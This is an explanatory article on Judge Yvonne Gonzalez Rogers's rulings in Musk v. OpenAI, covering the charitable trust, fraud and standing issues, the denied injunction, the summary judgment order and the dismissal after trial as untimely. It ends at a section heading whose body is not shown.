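# Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on OpenAI's nonprofit commitments in Musk v. OpenAI

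## The judge, the lawsuit and the two sides' cases

*Musk v. OpenAI* is a federal lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of abandoning the nonprofit purpose for which he had given it money. Some filings in the case, No. 4:24-cv-04722-YGR, call it *Musk v. Altman*, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case in Oakland, California. In March 2025 she refused to halt OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure, and in January 2026 she sent the case to trial. On 18 May 2026 she dismissed the claims that had been tried because they were filed too late, adopting the finding of an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge.

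Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk left its board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and between 2019 and late 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest about $13.75 billion in the for-profit side. The main question in the lawsuit was whether those steps broke an obligation to Musk that a court could enforce.

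### The judge

Gonzalez Rogers was born in Houston in 1965 and worked as a litigator at Cooley Godward (now Cooley) in San Francisco from 1991 to 2003. In 2008, California's Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, appointed her to the Alameda County Superior Court, although she is a Democrat. President Barack Obama nominated her to the federal bench in 2011, and the Senate confirmed her 89 to 6. She became chief judge of the Northern District of California on 1 July 2026, six weeks after the Musk verdict.

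Much of her reputation comes from cases against Apple. She dismissed a class action by iPhone app buyers, but the Supreme Court later sided with the buyers. In *Epic Games v. Apple*, she stopped Apple in 2020 from cutting off the software tools Epic provides to other developers, but would not order the game Fortnite back into the App Store because Epic's trouble there "appears of its own making". After a trial in 2021, she rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but ordered Apple to let developers point customers to other ways of paying. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt of that order. Ortutay and O'Brien noted in *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* (2025) that when Musk asked her for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a party from acting until the case is decided, she had last granted one in the Epic case.

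She also oversees the consolidated litigation over social media addiction, in which families, school districts and states accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of designing products that addict children. The companies relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields an online service from liability as the publisher of what its users post. In November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the platforms feature by feature. She held that Section 230 protected endless feeds, engagement-driven algorithms, the lack of default limits on session length and the timing of notifications about other users' posts. It did not protect weak age checks, poor parental controls, obstacles to deleting an account or filters that alter a user's appearance, because the companies could fix those without changing what they publish. The states' case against Meta went to trial before her in August 2026,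 with an advisory jury of eight.

### From state court to federal court

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024 in a California state court, mainly for breach of contract. According to OpenAI's later counterclaims (OpenAI, 2025), he argued that the certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange with Altman and a blog post together formed a written "Founding Agreement". He said this agreement required OpenAI to open-source its latest technology and barred it from licensing that technology to Microsoft. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims as legally insufficient. Musk's lawyers withdrew the suit without giving a reason on 11 June 2024, the day before the hearing on that request.

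Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024 with new lawyers. An amended complaint with 26 claims followed on 14 November. It added two plaintiffs: xAI, Musk's AI company, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who also worked for him. It also added several defendants, including Microsoft; Reid Hoffman, an investor who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI; and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers explained that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was made a defendant only because he had not answered Musk's invitation to join as a plaintiff.

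The most consequential addition was a claim for breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is property given for a specific charitable purpose, which the holder is legally bound to serve. The person who gives the property to create the trust, here allegedly Musk, is called the settlor. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling of 15 January 2026, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, lists the three things California law requires: a settlor who showed an intention to create a trust, some trust property, and a charitable purpose. Unlike a contract, a trust does not require a bargain between two sides, which was a real advantage for Musk because he had signed no agreement with OpenAI. He still needed standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and he had to sue within the statute of limitations, a deadline counted from when the claim arose or should have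 been discovered.

### Musk's case

Musk says he paid for an open-source nonprofit and the people running it deceived him. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation helps his case because it dedicated the organization to charitable or educational purposes, ruled out "the private gain of any person" and committed it to try to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

Musk was one of OpenAI's largest early donors. Gonzalez Rogers put his gifts at more than $44 million in March 2025 and at about $38 million in January 2026, after the parties had exchanged evidence. The lower figure includes $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. Much of the money passed through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose sponsor owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes.

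By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not cover the cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argued over a for-profit structure and who would control it. On 20 September Musk wrote that the others should either do something on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis.

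Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained in the litigation, are the hardest evidence for OpenAI to explain. After a meeting in November 2017, he recorded that the founders other than Musk "truly want the b-corp" (a for-profit company). He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and, days later, that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In March 2018, weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew.

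Musk's lawyers then point to how much OpenAI moved out of the charity. After creating the for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. Investors' returns were capped, but the cap was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after investors reached it. Altman had told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit". Musk says he grasped the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public.

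The notes have limits as proof of fraud. Musk had already given most of the money when they were written, and the writer's statement that he did not want to make a promise he might break does not clearly show a plan to deceive. Gonzalez Rogers still thought the notes could support a finding of intent. In her view, their timing was relevant to damages and the deadline for suing, but was no reason to keep the claim from trial.

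### OpenAI's case

OpenAI first argues that no document attached conditions to Musk's gifts. At a hearing on 4 February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". "That is just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake", she replied, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. OpenAI says that Musk made ordinary gifts to a charity for its general work, and that the intermediaries he gave through notified him in their paperwork that he was giving up control of the money.

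The commitment to openness was qualified from the start. In January 2016 Sutskever proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share science", and Musk agreed.

OpenAI also argued that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit, provided he ran it. At the founding, he had called the nonprofit form less than "optimal" and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside. In 2017, on OpenAI's account, he demanded to be chief executive with a majority of the shares and board seats, and told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed the larger share because a colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. That September, his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Sutskever objected that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator over AGI if he chose to. Musk then proposed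 folding OpenAI into Tesla. When the others refused, he left, with most of a promised $1 billion unpaid.

OpenAI questions Musk's motive, describing the suit as part of a campaign against a competitor he had predicted would fail. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, announced it in July and sued the following February. OpenAI also denies that it ever planned to turn the charity into a business. Under its plan, the nonprofit would continue to exist and hold shares in the for-profit arm, which would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well.

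The argument about Musk's motive as a rival carries the least legal weight, because such a motive does not defeat a valid claim. His own for-profit plans matter more because they bear on whether he ever made nonprofit status a condition of giving, but they do not settle that question. He could have been willing to own a company himself and still have refused to give money to one that others would own, and his September 2017 email can be read that way. Gonzalez Rogers also listed as undisputed that Musk insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

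### An early trial on part of the case

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction on 29 November 2024. At the February hearing, Gonzalez Rogers called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch". She expected a trial no earlier than June 2026 and more likely in early 2027. But she also said that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

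On 4 March 2025 she denied the injunction, calling the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up". She offered to try the charitable trust claim in the autumn of 2025, perhaps along with the related contract claims, if the rest of the case waited. She wrote that the full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028, and that the public had an interest in an earlier answer if the conversion was unlawful. Her offer separated the question of what OpenAI owed as a charity from the commercial fight between OpenAI and xAI.

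Ten days after the order, the parties jointly proposed moving the trial from autumn to December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift*. At a hearing on 4 April, Gonzalez Rogers chose 16 March 2026 instead, the date given in Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025). Her reason for not choosing December is unclear. By early January 2026 the trial was set for 30 March, and that month she moved it again, to 27 April, with 19 trial days running to 22 May, according to MLex's *US trial between Musk, OpenAI set to begin April 27 in Oakland* (2026).

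At the same April hearing she split the case into two phases, the first for the claims about OpenAI's nonprofit commitments and the second for the antitrust and related claims. She put the phase two claims on hold indefinitely, as Atkins reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (2025). Each side then proposed its own list of claims for phase one, and she adopted OpenAI's.

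### What survived the motions to dismiss

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a legal claim. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a few claims in March 2025. The claim over shared directors failed because Hoffman and Templeton had left OpenAI's board before Musk raised it, and the self-dealing claim failed because neither Musk nor Zilis was still a member of the nonprofit. She ruled on the phase-one claims on 1 May 2025 in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

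**Contract.** Musk lost his claim for breach of an express contract, one stated in words. Both sides agreed that no single document contained the contract, and Gonzalez Rogers did not accept emails sent between 2015 and 2019 as a substitute. He kept his claim for breach of an implied contract, which a court can infer from how people behave. He also claimed that OpenAI had breached the duty of good faith that comes with every contract. She dismissed that claim because it repeated the implied-contract claim, but allowed him to try again.

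**Unjust enrichment** is a claim that someone must give back a benefit it would be unfair to keep. It survived against OpenAI and Microsoft because it depended on other claims that survived.

Gonzalez Rogers let the fraud claim proceed because Musk had adequately alleged that the defendants promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit in order to get his money, while intending to use it for a venture that would enrich them. OpenAI argued that the three-year deadline to sue had passed, since Altman had told Musk about the for-profit subsidiary in a 2019 email. Gonzalez Rogers was not ready to decide that, because the email did not relate to OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the center of the alleged promises. The constructive fraud claim, which rests on the breach of a duty of loyalty, also survived because a contract or a charitable trust could have created such a duty.

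**Charitable trust.** She had refused to dismiss this claim in March and left that ruling in place.

Musk accused OpenAI's for-profit entities and Microsoft of interfering with his contract, aiding fraud and aiding a breach of duty. The judge dismissed all three claims against the for-profit entities because, under California law, an agent cannot conspire with its own principal, and Musk's complaint had treated the entities as extensions of OpenAI. She dismissed only the fraud claim against Microsoft. The alleged false promises ended in early 2019, Microsoft became involved that July, and its later conduct could not make it liable for earlier promises. She allowed the other two claims against Microsoft to proceed because Musk had plausibly alleged that it knew of his arrangement with OpenAI and helped to break it.

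The California false advertising claim failed because Musk said he had agreed to fund the project in June 2015, six months before the public statement that supposedly misled him. His own exhibits also showed that he had helped write that statement.

Musk and Zilis also sued Altman and Brockman on OpenAI's behalf, but they again lacked standing because they were no longer members.

**Racketeering.** Musk and xAI sued under RICO, a federal law against running an enterprise through a pattern of crimes. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not such crimes. The complaint also combined two injuries, Musk's lost donations and xAI's competitive harm, without alleging that Musk and xAI were legally the same. She gave the plaintiffs one more chance to plead the claim.

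Musk's side filed a second amended complaint on 22 May, and on 12 August Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the rewritten racketeering and good-faith claims for good. The new version had added no detail on how the defendants had run OpenAI through a pattern of racketeering, according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025). In another ruling that summer, she struck several of OpenAI's defenses and complained that the parties had "repeatedly over-litigated the case", a remark quoted in Gizmodo's *Judge Accuses Elon Musk and Sam Altman of 'Gamesmanship' in Court*.

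In October 2025, Musk dropped his implied contract claim and kept his unjust enrichment claim, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers had required him to choose between them. This ended his interference claim against Microsoft, which had depended on the implied contract. OpenAI and Microsoft then sought summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available only when no material fact is genuinely disputed. In January 2026, she denied OpenAI's request on the charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment claims. She left only one claim against Microsoft, that it had aided a breach of duty.

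### OpenAI's counterclaims and phase two

OpenAI had countersued on 9 April 2025, mainly over a 10 February offer in which Musk's lawyer, on behalf of xAI and a group of investors, proposed to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. OpenAI alleged that the bid was a sham, meant to frighten investors and complicate the restructuring. It said the letter included no evidence of financing and the price was a joke about a character in a science fiction novel. One backer, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million and suggested on television that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The countersuit alleged that the bid was part of a longer history of harassment, which included Musk's posts on X, his demand for OpenAI's records and the state suit he withdrew.

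OpenAI based two claims on this, unfair competition under California law and tortious interference, meaning wrongful disruption of its relations with investors, employees and customers. It asked for damages and an order against further interference. Musk moved to dismiss both claims, and Gonzalez Rogers refused on 12 August 2025. California's litigation privilege protects what people say during a lawsuit, but Musk's promotion of the bid in the media was too far removed from advocacy in court to qualify, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). She ruled that OpenAI could try to prove the bid was a sham, without finding that it was.

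OpenAI's counterclaims went into phase two, which in January 2026 also included nine of the plaintiffs' claims, according to the ruling published by FindLaw. Most of the nine alleged restraint of trade, monopolization and other antitrust violations under federal and California law. The rest included unfair competition and federal false advertising. The May 2026 dismissal covered only the claims tried in phase one, so it did not decide these nine claims or OpenAI's counterclaims.

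## Whether Musk's gifts created a trust he could enforce

Gonzalez Rogers examined the charitable trust claim in two main orders before trial. In March 2025 Musk had to show that he would probably win, and he failed to do so. In January 2026 he met a lower standard by showing that there was a real dispute for a trial to settle, so the two orders do not conflict.

### The injunction request

In her 16-page order of 4 March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the Supreme Court's four-part test for a preliminary injunction. A plaintiff must show that he is likely to win, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that fairness between the parties favors him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Federal courts in California may also use a sliding scale, which allows an injunction when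 a plaintiff raises only "serious questions" about the merits, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in his favor and he also meets the irreparable harm and public interest requirements.

Musk's side made four requests, and three failed quickly. xAI wanted to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from telling investors not to fund competitors, but it relied mainly on three newspaper articles and could not produce a sworn statement from any investor. Altman denied the allegation under oath and said that some investors would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they took more than a passive stake in a rival. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, which made irreparable harm hard to show. The requests about overlapping directors and self-dealing failed for lack of standing, for the same reasons the underlying claims did.

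Musk's remaining request, to bar OpenAI from taking any step toward becoming a for-profit, depended on whether his gifts had created a contract or a charitable trust.

### What the emails could prove

Musk had no gift agreement, so he offered emails as evidence. On 24 June 2015 he replied "Agree on all" to an outline in which Altman proposed a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world". In March 2016 Brockman wrote to him about the organization's altruistic aims, and Musk answered, "Sounds good." A month later Musk wrote that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. When Zilis sent him Altman and Brockman's proposed corporate structure in August 2017, he told her to encourage them to "go start a company". His ultimatum and Altman's "enthusiastic" reply followed in September. Musk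 also submitted his own posts on X from 2023 and 2024 accusing OpenAI of betraying its origins.

Some of these messages help Musk more than others. Those from 2015 and 2016 show that the founders shared a purpose, but none of them makes a payment depend on it. The September 2017 email does tie future money to nonprofit status. But Musk had stopped his large quarterly gifts by then, according to OpenAI, and his later payments went toward office rent. The posts on X came years after his last payment and are weak evidence of what he intended when he gave.

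Gonzalez Rogers called it "debatable" whether Musk's dealings with OpenAI's founders created a contract or a trust. She rejected OpenAI's claim that no evidence showed the founders had sought Musk's money on the basis of nonprofit commitments, and she found the emails "highly suggestive". She weighed them against evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She concluded that his chance of success was a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

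Gonzalez Rogers did not explain why a toss-up failed to satisfy the sliding scale, though it might seem to. The likely reason is that she regarded the other three parts of the test as "derivative of, and dependent on" the existence of a trust. If there was no trust, Musk had no hardship to weigh against OpenAI's, so a strong showing on fairness or the public interest could not make up for doubt about whether a trust existed.

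### Her findings if a trust existed

She added that if Musk did prove a trust, every other part of the test would come out in his favor.

On the public interest, Gonzalez Rogers cited OpenAI's incorporation papers in Delaware and California, which set out a charitable purpose, a ban on private gain and a promise that the technology would benefit the public. She wrote that if a move to a for-profit structure put any of that at risk, the public would benefit from an injunction. She used the papers here to show what the public stood to lose, not as terms that Musk had attached to his gifts, although his lawyers later relied on them as such terms.

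Gonzalez Rogers noted that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She therefore saw nothing unfair in barring OpenAI from changing its corporate form, provided the case moved quickly.

Her reasoning on irreparable harm was more unusual. Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI had raised tax-subsidized money and then moved the technology to for-profit companies. She asked whether they meant that people should not take a tax deduction for a gift that a nonprofit then converts to for-profit use, and they agreed. She accepted that such a conversion would cause "significant and irreparable harm", because public money would be paying for it.

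Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law expert at UCLA, found this part hard to follow. She said on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, a podcast episode recorded two days after the order, that only the Internal Revenue Service could really take a position on Musk's deduction. She also said that OpenAI itself had probably avoided little tax, since it was short of cash and its for-profit subsidiary would owe tax on any commercial income. She seems right about OpenAI's taxes, but a donor's deduction costs the public revenue whether or not the charity earns anything, and Gonzalez Rogers appears to have had that cost in mind.

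Musk's $97.375 billion bid for OpenAI's assets, made six days after the injunction hearing, weakened his position on harm. On 13 February 2025 OpenAI asked the judge to add the offer letter to the record, arguing that Musk could not oppose every transfer of the assets except one to himself. Musk's lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant". In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that she did not need to consider it because he had already failed to meet his burden, "although it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". She did not elaborate, but irreparable harm is harm that money cannot repair, and Musk had just put a price on the assets he wanted to protect. The bid affects the claim of injury to Musk more than the claim of injury to the public, which was the harm she accepted in the main text. She granted OpenAI's request to add the letter while calling it moot, although Local News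 Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported that she denied it.

### Doubt about the trust, not about standing

Several commentators thought Gonzalez Rogers doubted Musk's right to bring the claim. Lovely wrote in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that the judge had found Musk's standing "uncertain" and would essentially have granted the injunction if his standing had been clear. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours episode, also called standing the toss-up.

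Gonzalez Rogers considered it a toss-up whether a trust existed. She addressed Musk's standing separately, in footnote 11, where she found it "sufficient as a settlor given the modern trend in that direction" and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. She limited the finding to "purposes of this motion", so OpenAI could raise the issue again, and it did.

The question of whether Musk's gifts created a trust is easily confused with the question of whether he has standing, because he can't have a settlor's standing unless there is a trust. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, wrote in *Fortune* that Musk would lack standing if his gifts had created no trust. That is a fair account of what would follow from such a finding, but it was not the reason Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction.

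Whether the trust existed was itself part of the merits, and the judge had put the odds of that at about even. If standing had been the only obstacle, the rest of Musk's claim might have seemed nearly won. A former OpenAI employee told Lovely that Musk's chance on the merits, once he had standing, was "definitely over 75%".

Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, gave a reading closer to the ruling's text. He took the judge to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

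Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, was more doubtful. She told Meyer that a donor has no power to stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit unless the two have a binding contract. This is a good objection to a contract claim but a weaker one to a trust claim, because a settlor can create a trust without a contract.

Gonzalez Rogers also left open whether the conversion would breach a trust if one existed. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Lovely that a charity may change its purpose only when the original one is defunct. His example was the March of Dimes, which took up a new mission after polio was nearly eradicated. He thought OpenAI's purpose was clearly not defunct. Chan Loui expected OpenAI to reply that it was keeping its purpose and changing only the method, since it could not develop AGI for humanity's benefit without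 far more capital.

### Whether a donor can sue

OpenAI (2025) raised standing again in its October motion for summary judgment. It argued that a donor can enforce a charitable trust in California only if he kept a reversionary interest, meaning a right to get the property back if the recipient breaks the terms. Musk had said in the case that he had no such right. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument on 15 January 2026, in the ruling published by FindLaw, and explained her reasoning much more fully than she had in footnote 11.

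Gonzalez Rogers began with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 decision of the California Supreme Court. Until then, only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The court extended that power to people with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees, partly because the attorney general could not practically police every charity. Justice Traynor added, in a remark that was not part of the holding, that donors who direct their gifts to certain charitable purposes have an interest too. OpenAI relied on another passage in *Holt*, which requires "some definite interest in the property" and lists trustees, beneficiaries and holders of a reversionary interest as those who qualify.

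Both sides also relied on *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a 2005 California appeals decision. A donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA on the terms that, if UCLA did not meet certain conditions, the money would go to the university's San Francisco campus or another California medical school. The donor sued, and the court let the case proceed. OpenAI described this transfer clause as a reversion and said the donor had standing only because of it. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the money would have gone to another school, not back to the donor. She considered Musk's role in advising where his money went a "similar" interest.

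Gonzalez Rogers was right about where the money would go, but the comparison with Musk is loose. The donor in *L.B. Research* had written conditions and a named replacement for UCLA, while Musk had neither. OpenAI also cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California appeal in which the court called it "well established" that a settlor without a reversionary interest cannot sue. It cited two federal trial rulings that adopted the narrower reading of *L.B. Research* as well. She did not discuss any of the three.

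She relied mainly on a change in the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law that the American Law Institute writes and courts often follow. The Second Restatement, from 1959, expressly denied the settlor (the person who creates a trust) a right to sue over a charitable trust. In the Third, the institute deleted that exclusion and added the settlor to the list of people who may sue, explaining in a comment that a settlor has a special interest in seeing the trust's purposes carried out.

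OpenAI replied that California had never adopted the change, which the Third Restatement itself calls a "departure" from traditional doctrine, and that a federal court must apply state law as it stands, not predict how it will change. Gonzalez Rogers was not persuaded. In *Holt* the state supreme court had made the Second Restatement part of California law, and later California courts had treated the Third as its updated version. OpenAI had cited no case requiring courts to adopt it one provision at a time.

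Her answer is strong on general principle. But the California courts she quoted had said they "may look to" the Third Restatement for guidance, and she cited no California decision that had used the Restatement's new rule to let a settlor sue, so a higher court could reasonably disagree with her.

She also found that Musk had standing under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which allows a suit by someone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in charitable assets. OpenAI objected that the section covers only corporations organized under California law, and OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. She replied that California could apply its own law because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets there. Her reply addresses which state may regulate OpenAI, but not OpenAI's point about how the statute defines a corporation. She cited Musk's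 special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual" one as the interest the section requires.

Scholars of nonprofit law have long been wary of donor lawsuits. In a 2005 article that OpenAI quoted, Iris Goodwin wrote that nearly all modern American authorities deny a donor standing to enforce a restricted gift to a public charity unless the gift includes an express reversion. Her article predates the Third Restatement's new rule, which appeared in 2012. Brakman Reiser (2024) took a similar view of Musk's earlier state suit in *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit*, writing that he "may or may not be right" but was "surely the wrong person" to sue. Once a donor gives money away, it is no longer his, and even a contractual right to enforce a gift's terms does not let him police the charity's whole mission. This limit protects charities from nuisance suits and from competitors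 who might sue to extract value from them.

Gonzalez Rogers answered the worry about nuisance suits by saying that the court in *Holt* had been concerned mainly with suits by the general public. The worry about competitors is harder to dismiss here, since Musk owns a rival AI company. But Brakman Reiser conceded the main weakness of the traditional rule, which is that attorneys general are short of resources and may not want to take on several technology billionaires. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* shows that donors' advocates do not think existing law is enough either. The group has introduced a model bill in several states to give donors a legal way to enforce their intentions.

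### Money that passed through intermediaries

OpenAI also challenged Musk's standing based on how he paid. His money, about $38 million according to the January order, had gone through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and through YC.org. YC.org was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project that does not yet have its own tax exemption.

OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it, because the funds' sponsors owned the money and did not have to follow his advice. If anyone was a settlor, OpenAI said, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org. It added that no court had ever let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that later received the money.

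Its main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California. Philip Pinkert had sued the sponsor of his donor-advised fund over excessive fees. The court held that he lacked the concrete injury the Constitution requires for a federal lawsuit, because he had kept no right to advise on the money used for fees.

Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI read *Pinkert* too broadly. Pinkert sued his own fund over its fees, while Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received the money, for breaking the alleged terms of the gift. Musk had also kept and used a right to recommend that the money go to OpenAI, and neither side could point to a time when an intermediary had failed to pass the money on. The trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished that case from one like *L.B. Research*, where the donor had restricted the gift. Gonzalez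 Rogers added that a ruling for OpenAI would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

These are good reasons why *Pinkert* did not defeat the claim, but they do not fully answer OpenAI's point about ownership. If Musk could only recommend a grant, it is unclear how he could attach binding conditions to it, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that the sponsors had attached any. Gonzalez Rogers named Musk as the settlor in a footnote because he had created the trust, but she did not explain why the legal owners of the money had not created it.

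Musk also counted his time, expertise and contacts among his contributions. OpenAI answered that a trust needs property, and that skill and labor do not qualify.

### A general gift or a specific one

The remaining dispute was about purpose. Under the Third Restatement, a gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose does. For example, someone who writes a check to a hospital for its cancer research may have created a trust.

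OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts belonged in the general category. It said the restrictions his lawyers named were the same commitments in its certificate of incorporation and charter, which apply to every gift a charity receives. OpenAI reported no restricted donations in its tax filings or audited accounts. Musk had access to the filings and did not object.

Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. According to the ruling on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute over whether he had done so and left it for trial. She also rejected the idea that a donor's purpose must go beyond the charity's existing mission. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust even though such research is already central to the hospital's work, and that the same is true of a gift made on the condition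 that an open-source nonprofit stay that way. She did not adopt Musk's argument, which she called "novel, and unsupported", that the rule about general gifts applies only to the donating public and not to founders.

Her hospital example shows that a specific purpose can overlap with a charity's mission, but not that Musk chose one. A gift for research is restricted to one part of the hospital's work, whereas Musk's two terms described OpenAI as a whole. Remaining a nonprofit is the easier of the two to understand as a separate promise, because it restricts what the organization may later become. The open-source term is less firm if it comes from the certificate, which says only that OpenAI "will seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable". Anupam Chander, a Georgetown law professor who wrote alongside Brakman Reiser, called that a "loose commitment" and thought the founding language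 too open-ended to support Musk's case.

OpenAI could make this argument without denying that it had charitable duties. Its brief cited a 1953 California decision, *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, under which a purely charitable corporation holds all its assets in trust for the purposes in its articles. Chan Loui had likewise said on 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's assets were charitable because of its commitments to the public, whatever Musk expected when he gave. But Musk needed a separate trust, created by his own gifts, that he could personally enforce.

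Musk's testimony at trial did not help him much on this question. On 30 April 2026 he acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donation and said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and corporate charter (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI*, 2026). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. "What more do you need to know?" A jury could have taken this as proof that nonprofit status was the whole basis of his gift, or as an admission that he gave on the same terms as everyone else. The jurors never had to choose between these readings because they decided only that he had sued too late (Murray and Andhov, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, 2026).

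## Whether Musk sued in time, and how the trial ended

Whether Musk sued in time depended on what he knew about OpenAI's plans and when he knew it. Much of the evidence on this came from discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

### Brockman's notes and the sealed records

In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over control of a possible for-profit, Brockman wrote in his private notes, which Musk's lawyers call a diary, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He also asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin "the economics" and the others' ability to choose, according to the January 2026 order published by FindLaw.

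Brockman and Altman had already assured Musk of a commitment to the nonprofit when Brockman wrote in November 2017 that he did not want to claim one. He could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and he expected Musk to say, "correctly", that "we weren't honest with him in the end". He thought converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Yet in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

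That last message is awkward for OpenAI because it came two months after the private doubts, but it is hedged, since trying one's best is less than a promise. The November entry about wanting a for-profit followed a conversation between Brockman and Sutskever, so it is weaker evidence of Altman's intentions.

Newly unsealed material included emails, texts and a 2017 diary entry when Gonzalez Rogers heard the summary judgment motions in January 2026, according to Particle News. In her written order, she granted the parties' joint request to keep other material sealed, noting that much of it had no bearing on the motions, but warned that she would reconsider if they used the same documents as trial exhibits. In March, the parties were still negotiating over Microsoft's confidential business documents. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1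 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), she gave them points to guide their talks and told them to report back.

### Why the fraud claim could go to trial

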